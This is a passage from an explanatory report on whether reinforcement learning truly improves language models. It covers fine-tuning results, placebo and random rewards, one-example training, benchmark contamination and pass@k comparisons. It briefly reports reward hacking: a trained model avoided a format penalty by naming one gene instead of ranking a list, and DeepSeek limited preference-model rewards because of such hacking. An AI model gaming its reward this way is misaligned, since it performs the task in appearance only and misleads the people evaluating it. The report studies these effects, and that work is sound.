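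According to the write-up, the untrained model reasoned for so long in 36 percent of its answers that it ran out of tokens before naming any gene. A one-sentence instruction to use 200 words or fewer nearly eliminated this problem and raised the untrained model's score to 38 percent. That increase was more than half as large as the apparent gain from RL.

A second run used a pass/fail grader, which gave 1 for a correct first place and 0 for anything else. This model scored 48 percent with the original prompt but 38 percent with the shorter one, the same as the untrained model. The model trained with partial credit kept its score under both prompts. Its remaining 12-point advantage is a fairer estimate of what RL contributed.

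In 2025 OpenAI let verified organisations train o4-mini with reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* reported a 40 percent improvement at Accordance, a tax and accounting company. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* gave 39 percent for the same company. Among the other customers it listed, the legal AI company Harvey improved its citation extraction by 20 percent, and Runloop improved its generation of code for the payment service Stripe by 12 percent.

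These percentages are hard to interpret without starting scores. A 39 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 28 percent of questions answered correctly, or from 60 to 83 percent. In one of the most impressive results, Ambience Healthcare trained o4-mini to assign medical billing codes and compared it with 18 physicians on records that panels of clinicians had labelled. It reported a relative improvement of 27 percent over the physicians, and VentureBeat gave the difference as 12 points. If both figures describe the same test, the physicians scored about 44 percent and the model about 56 percent. This suggests that the model was useful, but o4-mini's score before training is missing.

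OpenAI has since been winding the platform down. On May 7, 2026, according to OpenAI, it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create training jobs until January 6, 2027. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI explained to developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

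This covers all fine-tuning, most of which was never RL, so it is not an admission that RFT failed to raise scores. But it does suggest that many customers could get what they needed without training. Sawers also reports that Laurie Voss, who works at the AI monitoring company Arize, thinks a few companies with specialist teams, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, are doing more RL than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts and tools around a model.

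RFT customers also lose their fine-tuned models when OpenAI retires the base model. RFT supported only o4-mini. *Deprecation notice*, a developer's list of OpenAI's announced shutdown dates, lists October 23, 2026 for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. A customer who wants the same gain on a newer model has to train again, if the provider still allows it.

### A small search agent

Most published gains come from models with billions of weights. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method also works on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has fewer than one billion. They trained it to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model writes a query, reads the five passages that come back, and either searches again or answers. The training questions came from MuSiQue, where each answer requires linking two to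 four facts.

The researchers compared three graders. The first, exact match, is the usual choice and gives 1 only if the answer matches a reference answer word for word. The second gives partial credit for overlapping words. The third adds a reward of 0.1 for a completely wrong answer in the correct format. They trained three models with each grader, varying the random order of the data, and tested them on 51,713 questions from seven collections, six of which were not used in training. The table gives the average share of exact matches after at most 180 training steps, the most that all nine runs completed. The untrained model scored 0.092.

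| Grader | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit with format reward | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Partial credit | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

All nine runs improved greatly. The best run, which used partial credit and trained for 310 steps, reached a score of 0.352, which was still rising when the computing budget ran out. Gains in all nine runs are stronger evidence of reliability than one high score, although every run used the same small model and training questions.

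Exact match did worst in every run, even though the test measured exact matches. If the grader made no difference, exact match would still have come last in all three runs about 4 percent of the time. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the cause is groups in which every attempt gets the same score. At the start of training, fewer than 5 percent of attempts were exact matches, so with five attempts per question, at most about a fifth of the groups contained a success. Partial credit gives a nearly correct answer a higher score than a badly wrong one, so more groups have differing scores to learn from. However, the researchers did not record the spread of scores within groups, and they note that larger groups might solve the problem equally well.

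Much of the difference between the graders came from how often the model finished. On questions that need several facts, the models trained on exact match gave no answer in 22.8 percent of cases, compared with 12.7 percent with partial credit and 5.0 percent with the added format reward. Among attempts that gave an answer after two searches, the most successful number of searches, exact match had the highest accuracy of the three. The gene-ranking model had similarly gained from not running out of tokens.

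Changing the prompt also raised the model's score before any training. Replacing a long default prompt with a minimal one multiplied the score by 6.6, and choosing the best of 12 variants multiplied it by about 1.7 again. Together these changes raised the score elevenfold, and the best RL run then raised it less than fourfold. RL added far more percentage points, because the prompt changes started from a score near zero. A team that measured its baseline with the default prompt could have reported a gain of more than fortyfold from the same training.

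The researchers picked the best checkpoint (saved version) of each run by its score on the test questions, which somewhat inflates every figure in the table. This could explain some of the smaller gaps between graders, but it is very unlikely to explain a tripling of the untrained score. The researchers also did not train a comparison model with SFT, so RL may not have been the only way to achieve that gain.

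### Physics research tasks

In December 2026, BenchFlow announced Feynman-0 Flash, which it trained from GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion weights. The training tasks were research problems written by physicists, and the model worked on them as an agent, running commands in a terminal. The physicists had finished writing all the original tasks by the end of July 2026. Three of the five benchmarks BenchFlow used to test the model came out after that date, so the physicists could not have copied them.

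| Benchmark | GLM-5.3-Flash | Feynman-0 Flash | Source of the starting model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics | 1.5% | 7.1% | Outside evaluator, rescaled by BenchFlow |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 4.8% | 10.0% | Outside evaluator, different software and time limit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 35.8% | 37.9% | Public leaderboard, with reasoning turned off |
| SciCode | 51.6% | 56.1% | Outside evaluator |
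| GPQA Diamond | 89.5% | 89.8% | BenchFlow, same setup for both models |

The score rose on every benchmark, including those that cover other sciences and general programming, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. FrontierPhysics, which BenchFlow itself created, has 56 tasks. Feynman-0 Flash solved four of them, and the starting model's score corresponds to about one. If the two models were equally good and the five successes were split between them at random, Feynman-0 Flash would get at least four 18 percent of the time.

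On Terminal-Bench-Science, Feynman-0 Flash had 24 hours for each task, while the evaluator had given GLM-5.3-Flash eight. The two models also used different agent software, the program that passes a model's commands to the computer. Either difference could raise the score without any training. GPQA Diamond was the only test on which the published scores came from identical setups, and the gain there was 0.3 points. Its questions are short, and the starting model had little room to improve on them, so the result is little evidence of whether training helped with research tasks.

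BenchFlow itself ran the starting model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on Terminal-Bench-Science to compare it with Feynman-0 Flash task by task. Over all its trials, Feynman-0 Flash solved six tasks that the starting model had not, five of them outside physics. This is weak evidence that the training taught something general about working through a long scientific task. BenchFlow concluded that tasks written by experts are an effective and scalable way to train scientific agents, but six more solved tasks are little evidence that the method scales.

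Narrow training improved an open model but left it far behind the best general-purpose models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33.3 percent on FrontierPhysics, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.1 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science.

### Runs that stalled, collapsed or lost

Failed runs mostly appear as asides in accounts of successful ones. Before its success with the 8-billion-weight Llama, *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* tried two models with 3 billion weights on the same gene-ranking task. The Qwen model stopped improving at a much lower accuracy. The Llama model had trouble with the required format, so the experimenter added a penalty for unnecessary text. The model then learned to avoid the penalty by naming a single gene instead of ranking the list. A model trained on only one of the two available gene datasets did poorly on the other, so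 the experimenter combined them.

Jayadas and colleagues describe similar trouble in earlier work on search agents. One team found RL alone too unstable to teach searching to models with between 0.5 and 1 billion weights, and succeeded only by distilling from a larger model. Another team, using models with 3 billion weights or more, found that partial credit did worse than exact match because the model stopped giving final answers. Adding a penalty reversed the ranking. Jayadas and colleagues saw no such collapse in their nine runs and could not say what triggers it. Even their pilot study, on a slightly smaller model, had led them to expect that the format reward would do worst. Evidently, a method's success on one model does not reliably predict its success on another.

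Guo and colleagues found that longer training on rewards from a preference model could lead to reward hacking, so they used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final training round.

The most direct comparison with a cheaper method comes from Andrew Jesson of TensorZero, a company that makes software for developers who build on language models. Jesson, in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, compared RFT with SFT on three tasks:

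- In customer service, RFT made the model worse, and SFT did better.
- In extracting data from text, RFT helped when there were few examples, but SFT on a larger set did better still and cost much less.
- In programming as an agent, RFT improved the model and SFT failed to.

RFT cost 100 to 700 times as much as SFT on the same data. At that price, a customer who can collect more examples will often do better to use them for SFT. RL has the advantage when good examples are hard to write but success is easy to check, as in the programming task. Three tasks from one company are too few to establish a general success rate, but they show that adding a grader does not always produce a gain.

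How often RL fails is unknown, because developers have little reason to publish failed runs. VentureBeat's list of the customers OpenAI highlighted includes only ones that saw improvements. Developers also rule out many unpromising tasks before training starts. In *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, OpenAI told customers that RFT would not help if their model scored either the minimum or the maximum on a test of the task. It advised them to pick tasks that the model could already solve occasionally, where experts agreed on the right answer and lucky guesses were rare. Developers who follow this advice should succeed more often, but on tasks chosen to suit RL. The success rate across all the tasks that people would like a model to learn could be much lower.

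## Tests with false rewards, tiny training sets and unseen questions

A model's score can rise during RL because the model has learned to finish its answers, dropped a bad habit or recalled a test question. Training with placebo rewards, which carry no information about the task, shows how much of a gain comes from such effects. If placebo rewards raise the score as much as real rewards do, the gain isn't evidence that the real rewards taught the model the task.

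### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. Many academic studies of RL started from this model. The researchers applied GRPO for 300 steps to one collection of mathematics questions, with 16 attempts at each, and changed only the rule for handing out rewards:

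- True answers: an attempt gets 1 if its final answer matches the key.
- Majority vote: the untrained model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer serves as the key.
- Wrong answers: the same, but only with questions on which the most common answer is wrong.
- Format: any attempt that puts something in the box for the final answer gets 1.
- Random: a coin flip decides.

The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which the untrained model scored 49.4 percent. The last two rows come from changing the prompt without any training.

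| Change | Gain in points | Share of the gain from true answers |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 93% |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | 13.8 | 47% |
| Placeholder Latin in the prompt | 19.4 | 67% |
| Response forced to begin with a plan to use Python | 15.0 | 52% |

Only the random reward carries no information about the quality of an attempt. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model often gives may still favor mostly sound reasoning, and it favors attempts that reach a clear final answer. The probability of a random reward had little effect on how much the model improved. It gained 15 to 20 points even when only one attempt in a thousand was rewarded, though the speed of improvement varied. The model did not change when no attempt was rewarded.

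The effect largely disappeared in other model families. Random and wrong rewards generally either failed to improve Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models or made them worse. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which is not specialised for mathematics, did improve when rewarded for wrong answers.

### Why random rewards can help

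Random rewards should do nothing on average. GRPO scores each attempt against its group, so the pushes up and down cancel, and a coin flip assigns them without regard to what the model wrote. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the limit on how far one batch of attempts can move the model. In their runs, GRPO updated the weights eight times on each batch. For every token, it compared the current probability with the probability at the time the model wrote the attempt. With a clipping limit of 0.2, the argument goes like this:

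1. While the ratio of the two probabilities stays between 0.8 and 1.2, random pushes up and down both count, and they cancel on average.
2. If the ratio drifts above 1.2, GRPO ignores further pushes up. Only pushes down remain, so the probability tends to fall back.
3. If the ratio drifts below 0.8, GRPO ignores further pushes down, so the probability tends to recover.
4. A token that starts at 0.85 can never be subject to the downward correction, because 1.2 × 0.85 is 1.02 and no probability exceeds 1. It gets only the upward one. A token that starts at 0.02 meets the downward correction as soon as it passes 0.024.

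Over many batches, likely tokens become likelier, and the model settles further into habits it already has.

Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers on MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9 percent of these answers right, but only 28.0 percent of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, or roughly half the gain from random rewards. That estimate is rough, since the model may have used code mostly on easier questions.

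Experiments suggest that the habit causes some of the improvement. Forcing the model to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" produced the 15-point gain in the table. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which never wrote code on its own, from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. When the researchers gave the format reward only to attempts without code, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. However, the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 with the same restriction, so code is only part of the explanation. The model also tended to repeat itself, and a reward for avoiding repetition raised its score too.

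The same process worked in reverse for OLMo2-7B-SFT. It wrote code in 98 percent of its answers but got only 21 percent of those right, compared with 40 percent of its plain-language answers. The format and wrong-answer rewards lowered its score when used alone. When the researchers also required attempts to contain no code, its score rose 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong-answer reward. False rewards can therefore help models outside the Qwen family if they discourage a method the model uses badly.

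The evidence that clipping explains these gains is less consistent. Without clipping, random rewards produced no gain on average. But when the researchers deleted the clipping step, results varied greatly between runs, and some runs still reached high scores. Their other way of avoiding clipping gave steadier results, but it also cut the number of weight updates to an eighth, which could have prevented a gain. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how widely the model spreads its probabilities. It warns that this can't replace training on a real reward, because a model can become more certain of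 a poor solution.

### Training on one question

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that RL on one problem improved a model's mathematics scores about as much as RL on 1,209 problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of Shao and colleagues' model. Training on copies of a single problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score it reached with the larger set. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for the larger set. If RL on the larger set were teaching the model mathematics, RL on one problem should have helped much less.

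Another problem that worked nearly as well asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 58 percent of 128 attempts. The answer key listed 12.8, which is slightly wrong, and the model produced that answer in 6 percent of attempts, often enough to give GRPO a training signal. Training on this problem raised the model's score on number theory questions from 24.2 to 79.0 percent. A question about a sail can't have taught the model number theory, so it must have had most of that knowledge already.

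It could have taught the model to finish its answers. Asked for the roots of an equation, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached an answer. About 40 percent of its responses on MATH-500 contained this kind of repetition, compared with about 2 percent for a Llama model. Wang and colleagues tested several alternatives to the real reward:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem | MATH-500 score |
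|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% |
| No reward, only a push towards more varied output | 63.4% |
| Reward for the answer 4, which is wrong but which the model can learn to give | 57.0% |
| Reward for a huge number that the model never guesses | 64.4% |
| Reward for 12.8, the answer in the key | 74.8% |

Most of these scores are the highest the model reached during training, so every row is slightly overstated. In a direct comparison, the format reward reproduced about 80 percent of the real reward's gain on MATH-500 and two-thirds of its average gain over six tests. The real reward added 7.4 points more than the format reward on MATH-500 and 5.8 more on average, so the reward's content mattered. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model could learn did more harm than giving no reward.

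Prompting gave a larger model much of the same gain as training. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a worked solution into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0 to 75.4 percent, while RL on the problem raised it to 79.2 percent.

Training on one example was less effective in models that lacked Qwen2.5-Math's mix of strong mathematics and poor formatting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on the six tests rose from 17.5 to 19.0 percent with one example, and to 19.8 percent with the full set of 1,209 problems. More data clearly helped a model that could already lay out a solution. A small Qwen model that DeepSeek had previously trained on R1's reasoning gained 6.9 points from one problem and nearly 12 from the full set.

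*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better still. It suggests that the skills a problem exercises matter more than the number of problems. A mathematics problem contains no biology, so the gain in biology must come from knowledge the model already had or from a better way of answering.

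### Memorised test questions

A model can also score well by remembering the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were published after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that model's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent. The researchers found similar memorisation in Qwen3, the next generation of Qwen models.

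This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't prove that memory caused the gains from random rewards. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems no model could have seen before, combining whole numbers up to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems.

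The answers are long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly, so a pass/fail grader would have given almost no signal. If the model answers *a* and the correct answer is *b*, the reward was instead

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 gets about 0.75 and an answer of 8,596 gets just under 0.5.

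With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong rewards gave unstable results, with small gains on the five-step problems that faded on the ten-step ones. When the researchers rewarded errors and penalised correct answers, performance collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct followed a similar pattern, but even with correct rewards it did not beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

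Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards work on Qwen. Their experiment shows that a real reward is necessary on unfamiliar arithmetic, but it doesn't isolate memory as the cause. Long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and the habits that random rewards strengthen may not help with long calculations. They also found that the model's answers before and after training shared much more wording on MATH-500 than on the arithmetic problems. They take this as a sign of recall, but the difference could also arise because the two kinds of problem call for very different text.

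Results on another test suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4 percent of the questions in Minerva Math, a set of 272 science and mathematics problems, when given 60 percent of each question. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments, its score on that test rose from 11.0 to 33.8 percent after RL on the 1,209 problems. Better formatting is a more likely cause of much of that gain. The format reward alone raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's score on the same test from 8.1 to 22.1 percent, while the real reward raised it to 29.8 percent.

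*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers of the network as responsible for the switch to memorised answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the study sets out to show, because a model could also start getting a question right by finishing its answer.

### Random variation in small tests

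Some published gains may be due to chance alone. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software picks. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model has a 30 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its score will have a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. Averaging ten runs, the minimum Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, reduces this to less than 3.

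Other details of the test made a similar difference. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. When a developer compares a new model's score with an older model's published score, the difference may therefore come from the computers used.

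The researchers then retested recent models under uniform conditions. Several teams had applied RL to a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and most of the improvements they reported were within the range of chance variation in the starting model's scores. RL on base models such as Qwen2.5-Math produced clearer gains, but the resulting models often still did worse than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions. Many RL-trained models also did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. One RL-trained model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, had consistent gains.

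SFT improved models more reliably in the same tests. But it had an advantage, because several of the SFT models had learned from solutions written by R1, a far stronger model, while the RL models learned only from their own graded attempts.

### Which gains survive

Chance can explain a gain of a few points on AIME, but not the larger gains on MATH-500. With 500 questions, chance gives a single score a standard deviation of only about 2 points, and Shao and colleagues' random reward alone raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21. Rewarding correct answers added another 7.7 points. For the smaller model, rewarding correct answers added between 7 and 9 points beyond the format reward, whether Wang and colleagues trained on one problem or on 1,209. Roughly three-quarters of the reported gain on MATH-500 therefore did not depend on information about which answers were correct.

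Published gains on these two models are weak evidence for a new training method unless they come with such a control. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and training with false rewards as well as real ones.

Some gains do depend on correct rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially with true answers but not with false ones. On the newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. On AIME 2025, which appeared after all the models Shao and colleagues tested, true answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. RL can therefore raise a score by more than better formatting or recall would.

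These experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights and fairly short training, so they provide weaker evidence about large commercial runs. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME 2024, about six times as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from random rewards on the same test. That gain is too large to be random variation, and tidier answers probably explain only part of it, but contamination remains a possible explanation. The gains in R1's two rounds of RL are harder to explain away because they matched what the rewards targeted, whereas a placebo should raise scores regardless of the target.

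## Comparing trained and untrained models over many attempts

To find out whether RL has taught a model to solve new problems, researchers give its base model many attempts at them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The wrong answers came from always choosing the most likely token. When the base model sampled tokens at random instead, it solved these problems on 23.5 percent of its attempts, and it solved every one within 64 attempts. RL had made the solutions more frequent, but the model could already produce them.

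### A two-problem example

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 10 percent of its attempts and problem B on 1 percent. Training raises A to 60 percent and lowers B to zero. The average chance of solving a problem then depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 19.2% | 48.7% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 50.0% |
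| 64 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B. The trained model solves A within a few attempts but never solves B, so its score stops at 50 percent, which the base model passes at the 18th attempt.

This loss barely lowers the trained model's pass@1, which would have been 30.5 percent instead of 30 if B had stayed at 1 percent. Researchers therefore need to look at many attempts to tell whether training has removed or added rare solutions.

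### The crossing curves

Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran the best-known comparison of this kind. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, was a runner-up for the best-paper award at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. For the main comparison they mostly used models that other teams had trained with RL and published:

| Field | Starting models | Tests |
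|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six, from grade-school problems to AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; a 14-billion-weight model distilled from R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista and MathVision, without multiple-choice questions |

The mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RL. In the other two fields, the starting models had already been fine-tuned. The two models in each pair got the same sampling settings and the same prompt, which contained no worked examples.

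The curves looked like those in the two-problem example. The trained model led at one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points. The base model caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts, or roughly 24 of the 272 problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model failed to solve four that its starting model could solve, and solved one that its starting model could not.

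Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, using six algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. On 821 other problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2 percent to between 23.8 and 28.1 percent. Pass@256 was 69.1 percent for the base model and between 67.0 and 69.7 percent for the trained models. On MATH-500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. Training hardly changed coverage in these runs, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that base models score higher at large *k* on every test.

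A clearer loss appeared when they continued the GRPO run:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the others, and coverage fell by more than 4 points. This looks like overfitting to a small set of problems. Stopping at step 150 would have kept most of the benefit and avoided almost all of the loss in coverage.

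Trained models give less varied answers than base models, which could explain why extra attempts help them less. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lack of variety is only part of the cause. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Penalising drift from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's rare solutions.

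### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the correct answer within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time, so some of the base model's successes that came only after many attempts could be luck.

Yue and colleagues had expected this objection and read the reasoning themselves on the hardest problems, those that a model solved on fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, and found a sound solution to 24. On AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The base model had solved seven of the hardest remaining questions. Five had at least one sound solution, one had none, and one was unclear. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. On the tests with images, each model had sound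 reasoning for seven of eight problems. These samples are small, but they suggest that most of the base model's rare successes were not lucky guesses. The programming results support this, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, came to a different conclusion with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. If *d* of *n* attempts meet both conditions,

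CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

which is the usual formula with a smaller number of successes. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. Nobody could read so many solutions by hand, so a model with 8 billion weights judged each one several times. The researchers then counted the reasoning as correct under three different rules: if any of the judgements approved it, if most did, or if all did.

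The base model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@k the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that test appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva Math.

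Lucky guessing therefore explains much of the crossing on AIME, where guessing is easiest, but not the results on programming. The judge is also a weak point, because it is much smaller than the models it judged and may have favored the careful style that RL encourages. Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest decisions by hand and found it fairly reliable.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a grader that checks only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the correct answer 90 percent of the time, unsound reasoning does so 10 percent of the time, and the model reasons soundly in one attempt out of five. The average reward is then 0.26 and its standard deviation is 0.44. Under GRPO, an attempt with sound reasoning gets an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about +1.5, and one with unsound reasoning gets about −0.4. Training therefore makes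 sound reasoning more frequent. This works only if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. If a model has a bad habit that happens to produce correct answers, training can strengthen the habit. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

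### Whether the trained model's solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues looked for the trained model's solutions in the base model's output in another way as well. They measured perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model. For a response of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(token | everything before it) )

Yue and colleagues calculated the base model's perplexity on 16 of the trained model's responses to each of two AIME problems. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token a probability of one half, on a geometric average. The trained model's responses were about as surprising to the base model as its own most typical responses. The researchers concluded that RL had added no new reasoning.

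Two problems are too few to support such a general conclusion. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a response can have low perplexity under the base model even if it depends on a few steps that model would hardly ever take. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains ten decisive ones, each of which the base model would choose once in a thousand tries. The base model would almost never make all ten choices, but the solution's perplexity would be only 7 percent higher than if those ten tokens had been certain.

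Distillation, unlike RL, produced a model that scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts each made. The distilled model had 7 billion weights and was trained on R1's solutions, and its base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yue and colleagues see this as a fundamental difference between distillation and RL. R1 is a far larger model that was itself trained with RL, so the comparison doesn't show where R1's own reasoning came from.

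In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues compared imitation and RL more evenly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems with SFT and with the RL method DAPO, then gave each resulting model 256 attempts per question. SFT kept or widened coverage on all six tests, while RL widened it on the two small AIME sets and narrowed it on the other four. On Minerva Math, RL scored 40.8 percent with one attempt, compared with 36.0 for SFT. With 256 attempts, RL reached 55.2 percent, compared with 66.9 for SFT and 63.2 for the base model. SFT therefore made this model good at answering on the first attempt and able to solve more problems over many attempts, though it needed written solutions to learn from.

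### Longer training

Most of the RL models in these comparisons had trained on one kind of task for a few hundred steps. Researchers at Nvidia argued in 2025 that this training was too narrow and too short for a model to explore. They developed ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to show that RL can widen coverage if it runs long enough on varied tasks.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a companion report from the same team, describes the training. The team started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and collected about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs. As in *Tülu 3*, a penalty kept the model close to a reference copy. A fixed copy would eventually have stopped all progress, so the team replaced it with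 a recent version of the model whenever scores stalled or fell. Pass@1 rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on the puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. On the hardest kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether coverage grew. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this directly by giving the starting model and two ProRL models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts on most questions. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Only 9 of those 48 were in mathematics.

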